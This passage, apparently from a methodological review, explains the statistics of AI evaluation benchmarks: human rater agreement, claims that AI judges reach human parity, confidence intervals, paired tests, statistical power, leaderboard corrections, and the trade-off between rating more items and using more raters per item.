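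These simulated models learned from the same raters who later tested them, an advantage that a general chatbot may not have. But the results help explain why the belief lasted. Older models missed much of what people based their judgments on, so they usually fell short of human agreement. Scores also tend to be higher where people agree more, which makes human agreement look like a limit.

Treating agreement between raters as an upper limit for models can be an expensive mistake. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a widely cited set of word-similarity ratings. Its creators collected new ratings partly because models had already matched human agreement on the older sets, which may still have been useful. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, describes this limit as a long-held assumption that AI evaluators now challenge. But the assumption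 still appears in *SelvaMask* (2026), a paper on outlining individual trees in images of tropical forest. It reports that its best model often exceeds the agreement between pairs of experts, and concludes that the model has effectively reached the "human-consensus ceiling".

A high agreement coefficient does not prove that a test set is good, though people have long assumed it does. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, test this assumption with a model in which raters always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Suppose two raters label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. The 100 disagreements suggest that the raters agreed by luck on about another 100 hard items. At 95% confidence there could be as many as 125 of these lucky agreements, so nearly 14% of the agreed labels could be arbitrary.

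Two algorithms that do equally well on the easy items could then differ by up to 35 correct answers through luck on the hard ones. That figure is a deliberately loose bound, and the usual normal approximation gives about 16, or 1.8% of the 900 items. To keep noise in the agreed items below 5%, the two raters could disagree on only 33 items, a kappa of 0.93. Five raters could produce a cleaner set with a much lower kappa. If all five agreed on 660 of the 1,000 items, kappa would probably be around 0.64, but no more than 5% of those 660 labels would be noise.

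Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing only on the agreed items and reporting how noisy those items are likely to be. This makes sense when disputed items have no settled answer. It is less suitable for a safety benchmark meant to represent public opinion, because a 65–35 split is a real majority and dropping such items changes what the benchmark measures.

### When "above human agreement" means less than it seems

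Readers can also make the opposite mistake and call a model human-level or better because it scores above human agreement. Many papers make an uneven comparison, scoring the model against the majority or average of a panel but measuring human agreement between pairs of individuals. In the running example, a single rater is right 80% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of only 73% would match the majority of three raters on 68% of conversations, and so appear to equal human agreement. With five raters per conversation, a model would need a true accuracy of only 70% to reach the same score.

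*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares an AI judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between individual experts (120 pairs), and concludes that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another. But an individual expert would probably also correlate better with the average of the other 15 than with any one of them.

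In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests automated ratings of scientific figures, the system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper notes that these are different quantities. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* compares its image judge with both the majority of four people and each person separately. The judge's kappa against the majority was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. Against each person it was between 0.53 and 0.58, and pairs of people averaged 0.53. Most of the judge's apparent lead therefore came from comparing it with the majority, which is less noisy than one person's ratings.

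We learn little from even a fair comparison when people barely agree. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot study, the kappa between two human readers was only 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert slightly more than the other reader did. Two of the models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so checking the models only against one another would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were.

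### Clear items and contested items

An overall agreement figure can also hide where a model's errors are. Elangovan and colleagues examined this with MNLI, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Five people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the majority human answer. They then sorted the pairs by how many of the five people had agreed.

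| Human labels | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and human majority | Model matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The model gave a different answer on 11% of the items where all five people agreed, although it is as good as a person judging by the first row. These answers account for about a third of all its mismatches. People disagreed mostly on hard items, while the model also went wrong on easy ones. That would be a serious fault in a safety classifier, since missing a conversation that everyone considers unsafe is worse than siding with the minority in a close call.

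The human figures in the lower rows should be read with care, however. The researchers sorted the items using the same labels from which they calculated human agreement, so alpha had to be 1.00 on the unanimous items. A sixth rater would not have matched the other five every time. If q were 0.8 on every item, the sixth rater would have disagreed with a unanimous five about 20% of the time. The bottom row has the reverse problem, because choosing items on which people disagreed guarantees a low alpha among those people. A fairer test would sort the items by some raters' labels and compare the model with other raters.

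Elangovan and colleagues demonstrate the effect on contested items with a labeller that answers at random. Each item gets two simulated human labels, each chosen from the same two options. When the humans disagree, the random label always matches one of them, so it agrees with each human half the time on average. When the humans agree, it also matches them half the time. If two-thirds of the items are disputed, the humans agree with each other on 33% of items, while the random labeller agrees with each human on 50%.

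This can happen only in a set with an unusually large share of disputed items. Two raters drawn from the same population will on average agree on at least half the items in a two-label task, even if both toss coins. A random labeller therefore won't on average beat human agreement on a whole benchmark, but it can easily do so on a subset of disputed items. For the same reason, the model's 0.37 against 0.04 in the bottom row is not evidence that it handles hard items better than people do.

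Sorting items by agreement shows where a model departs from raters but not why. In one item from SNLI, a similar dataset, the first sentence describes two women embracing with takeaway packages and the second describes men fighting outside a deli. All five raters called this a contradiction, while Llama 3.1 8B called it neutral. Both sentences could be true at once, and the model's instructions defined neutral as impossible to determine without more information. The raters seem to have assumed that both sentences described the same scene. Better instructions might remove some such mismatches.

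The result was more worrying on DICES-350, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety labels from over 100 people. Llama 3 70B matched the majority on only 39% of the conversations. On those where at least 80% of people agreed, it matched only 34%, and alpha was −0.41, well below chance. Random error would not produce such a low alpha, so a systematic cause is more likely, such as a different standard of safety or a mismatch in how the model and the people understood the question. Elangovan and colleagues say the result needs much deeper investigation.

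### Comparing accuracy when nobody knows the right answers

Ideally, a claim of human parity would be based on comparing how often models and people are right, rather than how often they agree. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to do this without knowing the right answers. They calculate an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the rater's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

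The upper bound comes from how often raters agree. Two raters always agree when both are right. If one rater being right makes the other at least as likely to be right as usual, then both are right with a probability at least equal to the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all raters, this gives

average rater accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between raters)

With 68% agreement the bound is 82.5%, a little above the true 80%.

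The lower bound is the model's observed agreement with the panel's combined label. This bound holds if, on items where the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the panel's mistake. Model A scores 78.3% against panels of five, which is below 82.5%, so it fails the test. More raters wouldn't help, because even A's true accuracy of 82% is below 82.5%. A model can therefore fail this test and still be better than a typical rater.

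Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten crowd workers looked at images and named the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results. On SNLI, the upper bound for people was 87.9% and the best model scored 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9% confident that the model beat the average rater. On a smaller test of whether sentences are positive or negative, the bound for people was 93.9% and the best model scored 97.1%, but they were only 62% confident.

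The second assumption is the weak point. The models in the image tasks learned from computer-generated pictures with known contents, so they could not have learned the raters' mistakes. The SNLI models, however, learned from human labels collected for the same dataset. If they picked up errors that the raters share, their agreement with the panel overstates their accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of trusted answers where possible. They also use "superhuman" to mean only better than the average individual. In the running example, the majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, well above model A's accuracy.

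### Choosing a human baseline

The right baseline depends on what the model is supposed to replace. The table compares people with people, then puts model A and a perfect model in place of the first person or panel. It assumes that q = 0.8 on every conversation and that errors are independent.

| Comparison | People | Model A | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater against another | 68.0% | 69.2% | 80.0% |
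| One rater against the majority of three others | 73.8% | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Majority of three against the majority of three others | 81.4% | 75.3% | 89.6% |

Agreement between raters provides a baseline for testing whether a model agrees with people as well as another person would. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable AI behaviour, used this baseline to check its automated judge on 90 possible violations. The judge's kappa with individual people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. With only 90 items, the judge's true agreement could be several points lower than that between people, or slightly higher. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) averages a judge's kappa with each of three people and compares the result with the kappa of 0.801 between those people.

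How close a model comes to the level of agreement between people can vary between questions within one study. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between AI judges and individual people was 88% of the correlation between people for task quality, but 58% and 66% for two more subjective measures.

The leave-one-rater-out method, which compares one rater with the rest, suits a benchmark that scores models against a majority or average, provided that the model and the held-out rater are scored against the same group. If the model's target also includes the held-out rater's rating, that target is slightly less noisy than the rater's.

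Only a comparison between two panels shows whether a model could replace the whole panel behind the answer key. That comparison requires either twice as many ratings per item, or splitting the existing raters into smaller panels and estimating how much better the full panel would do than the smaller panels. Further tests are needed to show whether a model can safely replace some of the raters. Model A does slightly better than a single rater on the first two comparisons, but scores six points below a second panel of three.

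## How large must a gap be before a benchmark can detect it?

Model A's true lead over model B is 2 points, but a leaderboard that uses one rater per conversation would show a lead of 1.2 on average. How much to trust that lead depends on how much it would change with a different sample of conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a framework for calculating this. It treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items, so each score is an estimate of how the model would do on all of them.

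Few benchmarks choose all their items at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 17% drew even some of their items at random. Miller's formulas account for chance variation in which items are selected, but not for the bias introduced when a builder tends to pick unusual ones.

### The standard error of one score

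The standard error of a score is its standard deviation across repeated samples of items. For accuracy it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the accuracy. If model B matches the label on 80% of 1,000 conversations, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, known as the 95% confidence interval, contains the true value for about 95% of samples. B's interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%, which includes A's true accuracy. Halving the width takes four times as many conversations.

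The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when a benchmark has few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracies. At 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend alongside Bayesian methods, runs from 84% to 100%.

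Bootstrap intervals for accuracy and F1 were also too narrow at these sizes. A safety benchmark with thousands of items can still have this problem if it reports separate scores for harm categories with a few dozen items each.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If A and B answered two separate samples of conversations, the standard error of the gap between them would be

SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

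With 1,000 conversations each and perfect labels, the standard error is 1.75 points, only slightly smaller than the true gap of 2 points.

Models on a leaderboard usually answer the same items, which allows a paired comparison. For each item, subtract B's score from A's. The result is 1 if only A matches the label, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. If d is the share of items on which exactly one model matches, and g is the expected gap, then

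SE(gap) = √((d − g²) / N)

When two models are scored on the same conversations, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the shared part of the drop cancels out of the difference between them. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing reduces it whenever the models tend to score low on the same items.

If the labels are perfect and A and B make errors independently, comparing them on the same conversations does not reduce the standard error. Only A is right on 0.82 × 0.20 = 16.4% of conversations and only B on 0.18 × 0.80 = 14.4%, so d is 0.308 and the standard error is again 1.75 points. If only A were right on 6% and only B on 4%, the gap would still be 2 points, but the standard error would fall to 1.0 point.

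Real models share many of their mistakes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference between two models of similar accuracy p is about p(1 − p), half of what independent errors would give. For two models near 80% accuracy, exactly one is right on about 16% of items. The data come from benchmarks with correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so this rule of thumb may not carry over to human judgments of safety.

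Noisy labels are another reason to use the paired formula. On a two-label task, when A and B give different answers, exactly one of them matches the rater's label. A rater's mistake moves the point from one model to the other but leaves d unchanged. The same mistakes affect both scores, so the scores are correlated even if the models' errors are independent. With 1,000 conversations and one rater each, the unpaired formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while the paired formula still gives 1.75.

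The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong scores is McNemar's test, which uses only the items where exactly one model matches the label and tests whether they split between the models more unevenly than coin tosses would. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tried five versions of the paired test on simulated benchmarks of 500 items. When the models were equally good, all five gave false positives close to 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. The failures that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 or fewer items therefore seem to mostly disappear by 500.

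### Related items

All these formulas assume items are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several rewordings of one harmful request. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all the questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by accounting for how much scores within each group vary together. Miller applied them to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H. The correction can also be applied to paired differences, which is the version to use when comparing models.

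A simple approximation multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items per group, and ICC is the intraclass correlation of the differences, the share of their variance that lies between groups. Suppose the invented benchmark's 1,000 conversations consist of five rewordings of each of 200 scenarios, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, so the benchmark is only as informative as about 556 independent conversations.

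Even a tiny ICC can matter when groups are large. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, and most of that gap came from particular subjects. The ICC for this comparison was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5.

Whether to treat subjects as groups depends on what the comparison is meant to show. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, they are not a sample and need no correction. If the claim is about knowledge in general, the correction is needed because another benchmark builder might have picked subjects that favoured the other model. The same applies to categories of harm in safety benchmarks. A lead that comes from two categories out of ten is weak evidence about harms that the benchmark leaves out.

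### Noise in the models' answers

A chatbot may answer the same item differently on different runs. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two in Wang's comparisons, and averaging several runs per item reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% would need a gap of about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and averaging together reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

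Running the model repeatedly doesn't reduce rater noise. If the one rater assigned to a conversation gave the minority label, every run is scored against that label. In Wang's terms, a fixed set of noisy labels is part of the data noise, and only more items or more ratings reduce its effect. Error bars that show only how a score varies between runs are too short, because they leave out variation from the choice of items and raters.

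### The number of items needed

A gap is significant at the 5% level, in a test that allows for either model being better, if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that size, the observed one will fall short about half the time, so power is only 50%. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting g equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives the sample-size formula:

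N = 2.80² × (d − g²) / g²

Miller's more general version splits the variance into one part from the choice of items and another from the randomness in each model's answers. The second part is divided by the number of answers per item.

With perfect labels and independent errors, the running example needs 7.85 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 conversations. With one rater each, d stays at 0.308 but the gap g shrinks by the factor 2q − 1, from 0.02 to 0.012, which raises the requirement to about 16,800 conversations. Because the formula divides by g², rater noise multiplies the number of conversations needed by about 1/(2q − 1)², which is 2.8 at q = 0.8, 6.25 at q = 0.7 and 25 at q = 0.6.

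The minimum detectable gap comes from solving the same formula for g with N fixed. It equals 2.80 standard errors, divided by 2q − 1 to express it as a gap in true accuracy. The table assumes q = 0.8 wherever there is a rater.

| Items where only one model is right | Items needed for a 2-point gap, perfect labels | Items needed, one rater | Minimum detectable gap with 1,000 items, perfect labels | Minimum detectable gap, one rater |
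|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.8% (independent errors) | 6,040 | 16,780 | 4.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 16% | 3,130 | 8,710 | 3.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 1,950 | 5,440 | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 4% | 780 | 2,170 | 1.8 points | 2.9 points |

Two versions of the same model, which share most of their mistakes, are therefore much easier to compare than two unrelated models. The last two rows may understate the requirement, though, because conversations on which similar models disagree are more likely to divide people too. If raters give the majority label only 70% of the time on the items in the 10% row, the requirement rises from 5,440 to about 12,300. The calculation also treats every rating as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for the behaviour of individual raters raises p-values, so the real requirement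 may be higher still.

In one example, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 items to detect a 3-point gap between two models when their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. The correct number for this example is 727. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses. Even so, 1,000 questions are too few for most close comparisons between models whose answers are scored right or wrong, as the table shows, because such scores vary more than the ones in the example.

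Standard software can introduce a larger error. Some calculators, including G*Power and a common package for the R language, return the number of items per model for an unpaired comparison. It is tempting to multiply this by 1 minus the correlation between the models to allow for pairing. Kotawala shows that the result is about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items when the comparison needs 1,028. (Kotawala also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but it is a paired formula.)

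Builders can publish the minimum detectable gap with the benchmark. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports it using the paired formula, averaged over all pairs of the nine models it tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum detectable gap is 0.008 for PatientInstruct and 0.087 for N2C2. A lead of 0.03 would be easy to detect on PatientInstruct but far too small to detect on N2C2. *MedHELM* says these figures support the significance of the differences it found, but only a test of each difference can show whether it is significant.

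### How often benchmarks have been too small

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem to the attention of language processing researchers. The paper estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test in GLUE, then a leading set of language-understanding tests, could detect with 80% power. It compared these estimates with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

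| Test | Items | Minimum detectable gap | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

The three smallest tests could not reliably detect the improvements researchers used them to measure. Most of the papers did not report a significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated what one would have shown. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

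Studies that asked people to rate text did worse. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons between a new model and its best competitor from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of these comparisons, and the most common design had three ratings per item. For a third of the comparisons, the papers did not report the number of ratings per item.

Simulated rating studies, based on the variation between items and raters in several large datasets, provide estimates of power. Under typical conditions, three raters and 100 items would reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost a full point on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

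Later evidence suggests that practice has been slow to change. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed from conferences between 2018 and 2024, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure doesn't show how many had enough power, but a builder who reports no uncertainty is unlikely to have calculated power. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings and concluded that current practice is not sufficient. Some of its comparisons needed 25,000 to 50,000 ratings, more than test sets usually contain.

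Kotawala provides recent figures for two public leaderboards of tests that have correct answers. A comparison between two models counts as unresolved if the benchmark has too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Among five models of similar size on four tests, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved, including every gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved, or six when questions were grouped by subject. These tests have thousands of questions and little label noise, so safety benchmarks with a few hundred human-rated items are likely to leave a larger share of comparisons unresolved.

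A gap can be statistically significant even when the benchmark has too few items to detect it reliably. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 items, two models were 0.46 points apart, and the usual version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049. The benchmark had only about half the items needed for 80% power at that gap. An exact version of the test gave 0.054, so whether the gap was significant at the 0.05 level depended on the version used.

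### What low power does to the results

With 1,000 conversations, one rater each and independent errors, a test would detect A's lead over B only about 10% of the time. Following the statisticians Gelman and Carlin, Card and colleagues describe two ways that low power also makes significant results less trustworthy.

When a benchmark has too little power, its significant results exaggerate the gaps between models. In this benchmark a gap must reach 3.4 points to be significant, but the expected gap is 1.2. A result is therefore significant only when the sample shows an unusually large gap by chance, and the significant gaps average about 4.3 points, three and a half times the expected size. A reader who sees only significant results will think the models are much further apart than they are.

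In a milder case from Card and colleagues, two models differ by 2 points and have the same outcome on 90% of 500 items, which gives a power of about 25%. A significant result would on average overstate the gap by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. If researchers mostly publish significant results, small studies should therefore report larger differences than big ones. Card and colleagues surveyed rating studies and found only a slight tendency of this kind, which could easily have been due to chance.

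The other risk is that B, the worse model, scores higher. With 1,000 conversations and one rater each, this would happen about a quarter of the time. A significance test filters out most of these reversals, and only about 4% of the significant results would favour B. With 200 conversations, power is about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, and nearly one in five significant results would favour B.

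A statistically significant observed gap is likely to be exaggerated, even if the labels are unbiased and no one has made a mistake. Calculating power from that gap after the fact is therefore misleading. Power calculations should start from a gap that would matter in practice, chosen before looking at the results.

### Comparing many models at once

A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still find a significant difference in about two of those pairs on average, and the top model would be first by luck. Suppose ten models all have B's true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors, and a benchmark scores them on 1,000 conversations with one rater per conversation. The highest score would average about 1.9 points above the group's mean, which is more than the 1.2-point lead expected from A's real advantage over B.

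The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 tests must have a p-value of at most 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on the leaderboard to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

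Stricter thresholds require more items. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction multiplies the number needed by 2.11 for 40 comparisons and by about 2.14 for 45, the number of pairs among ten models. On a ten-model leaderboard, reliably detecting A's lead over B would take about 12,900 conversations with perfect labels and 36,000 with one rater each. If a leaderboard keeps adding models and items, someone who checks it repeatedly will eventually see a significant gap by chance. Thresholds that remain valid under continuous checking roughly doubled the number of items needed on MMLU-Pro.

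The size of the correction depends on how many comparisons a claim involves. A developer who planned in advance to test whether one new model beats its predecessor makes one comparison and needs no correction. Someone who searches the leaderboard for the largest gap has in effect made all 45 comparisons and needs to correct for all of them.

Readers of leaderboards mostly care about ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses the corrected tests to give each model a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. In a table of ten models, one that is not significantly different from any of the other nine would have a range from first to tenth, whatever its listed position.

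They applied this to 15 models on MMLU, an older knowledge test, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as an independent item, the models were clearly separated. This overstates the evidence, because different wordings of the same question are not independent. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the models' ranges overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Within virology alone, almost all the models were indistinguishable.

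Very large benchmarks can have the opposite problem, since almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin, such as 2 points, rather than zero. With noisy labels, a margin applied to the observed scores requires a larger true lead. At q = 0.8, for example, a margin of 2 observed points requires a true lead of 3.3 points.

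## Is it better to rate more items or to use more raters per item?

With money for 16,800 ratings, a benchmark builder could collect one rating for each of 16,800 conversations, three for each of 5,600 or five for each of 3,360. Dorner and Hardt prove that one rating per item is best for finding the more accurate of two models. Korn and Welty, summarising a series of simulations, say that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what each group measured, how far apart its models were and how those models answered.

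### The case for one rating per item

Dorner and Hardt consider a two-label task and a builder who has a fixed number of ratings to allocate, without knowing which models the benchmark will compare. Each item gets K raters, so a larger K means fewer items. K is odd so that the raters' vote can't tie. The model with the higher observed accuracy wins, and Dorner and Hardt ask which K gives the better model the best chance of winning.

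Their gap variable, G, is the paired score difference from the previous section, which is 1, 0 or −1 on each item, with the worse model's score subtracted from the better one's. The better model wins when the values of G add up to more than zero. If the worse model has true accuracy p, the better one leads by a true gap t, and all errors are independent, then

P(G = 1) = qt + p(1 − p − t)

P(G = −1) = (1 − q)t + p(1 − p − t)

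In the running example, these are 16.0% and 14.8%. Panels of three raise the label accuracy from 0.8 to 0.896, which changes the two figures to 16.2% and 14.6%, a small improvement for three times as many ratings per item.

The table applies the sample-size formula from the previous section to several panel sizes. The last column gives the chance that A scores strictly higher than B when the builder collects 3,300 ratings.

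| Ratings per item (K) | Items needed for 80% power | Ratings needed | Chance that A wins with 3,300 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,780 | 16,800 | 89% |
| 3 | 9,630 | 28,900 | 82% |
| 5 | 7,720 | 38,600 | 78% |
| 11 | 6,330 | 69,600 | 71% |

At q = 0.8, even perfect labels would reduce the number of conversations needed by a factor of only 2.8. A panel of three triples the cost of each conversation, so no panel can lower the total cost. The uncertainty that remains with perfect labels comes from the choice of conversations, and only more conversations can reduce it.

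When q is lower, perfect labels would save more, so the argument needs another step. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of bounded values strays far from its expected value. Here it gives

P(the better model does not win) ≤ exp(−N × E[G]² / 2)

where E[G] is the expected gap. With the same number of ratings, single ratings allow K times as many items. They therefore have the lower bound if

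√K > (2M_K(q) − 1) / (2q − 1)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the panel enlarges the expected gap. For K = 3 it simplifies to 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5, below √3 ≈ 1.73. At q = 0.8, a panel of three enlarges the gap by 32%, but it would need to enlarge it by 73% to match single ratings on three times as many items. Dorner and Hardt prove the same inequality for every larger panel.

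The formula also shows that repeating ratings is most wasteful on clear items. When the true gap is small, panels of three need about a third more ratings than single raters if q is close to 0.5, 72% more at q = 0.8, and nearly three times as many if raters almost always agree.

A comparison of bounds is not yet a proof, because one bound might be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt close this gap with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the chance of a wrong choice falls as the sample grows. For a variable that can only be 1, 0 or −1, each extra item eventually multiplies that chance by about

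2√(P(G = 1) × P(G = −1)) + P(G = 0)

In the running example, adding three conversations with one rating each multiplies the theorem's upper bound on the chance of a wrong choice by 0.99930, while adding one conversation with three ratings multiplies it by 0.99959. This difference compounds. After 30,000 ratings, the theorem guarantees that the chance of a wrong choice is below 0.1% with one rating per conversation, but only below 1.7% with three.

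The theorem also gives much better guarantees for leaderboards than Hoeffding's bound does. Suppose the best model has a true accuracy of 85%, its rivals have 75%, and q is 0.75. With 1,500 single ratings, Cramér's bound guarantees at least a 95% chance of finding the best of 17 models, while Hoeffding's bound can't guarantee that chance even with only two models.

The proof covers budgets above some unstated size. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of model accuracy, label accuracy, gap and budget. One rating per item was consistently best, and they conjecture that it always is.

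### When extra ratings pay

The theorem counts only ratings and ignores the expense of obtaining conversations to rate. That is a fair approximation for a company with millions of logged chats, but not for a benchmark whose prompts come from specialists in chemistry or child protection.

If preparing a new conversation costs as much as c ratings, the total cost is N × (c + K). In the running example, panels of three become cheaper than single ratings once c exceeds about 1.7. Panels of five overtake panels of three at about 5.1, and panels of seven overtake panels of five at about 12.5. Panels help less when a benchmark mixes clear and contested items. In the mixed benchmark described earlier, c must reach about 3.5 before panels of three are worth using, assuming A's lead is the same on both kinds of item.

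A builder who already knows which two models to compare can save more ratings by collecting them only for the conversations on which the models differ, since the others always give G = 0. Models A and B differ on 30.8% of conversations, so 16,780 conversations would need only about 5,200 ratings. But these labels can't be used to measure how accurate either model is, and they are of little use for comparing later models.

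Dorner and Hardt also suggest that a more flexible scheme might compete with single ratings, such as collecting two ratings and adding a third only if they differ. This gives the same label as a panel of three but uses an average of 2.32 ratings per conversation at q = 0.8. The total falls from 28,900 ratings to about 22,300, which is still a third more than single ratings require.

Panels can also help when label errors favour the worse model, as in the earlier example of a reversed ranking. They can help, too, when rater agreement varies much more among the items that only the worse model gets right. A panel's vote then improves those labels less than the others, which favours the better model.

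Finally, using one rating per item understates a model's accuracy unless the builder can apply the correction described earlier. A company that promises to catch 95% of unsafe conversations may therefore reasonably pay for several ratings per item, even though a company that is only choosing between two classifiers should not.

### How the simulations work

The evidence for using more raters per item comes mainly from a simulator, the Variance Estimation Toolkit. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built the original version in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* to find out how accurately one test set can estimate a p-value when both people and models vary in their answers. Later papers, including *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used versions of it to choose the number of items (N) and the number of raters per item (K).

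1. The researchers take a real dataset with several ratings per item and fit one distribution to the items' average ratings and another to their standard deviations.
2. For each of N imaginary items, the simulator draws an average and a standard deviation from these distributions, then draws K human ratings.
3. A perfect model gives K answers to each item, drawn from the same distribution as the human ratings. A perturbed model also gives K answers, but the simulator first shifts the item's average by a random amount between −ε and ε.
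4. The simulator scores both models against the human ratings, records the gap, and repeats the process many times.
5. It then pools the two models' answers and draws both models from the pool, which makes them equally good, and records the gaps that arise by chance.
6. The p-value is the share of these chance gaps that are at least as large as a gap from step 4, averaged over all the gaps from step 4.

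A combination of N and K passes if this average p-value is below 0.05. This standard is slightly weaker than the 80% power used in the previous section. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 64% power in a two-sided test, and reaching 80% would take about 45% more items.

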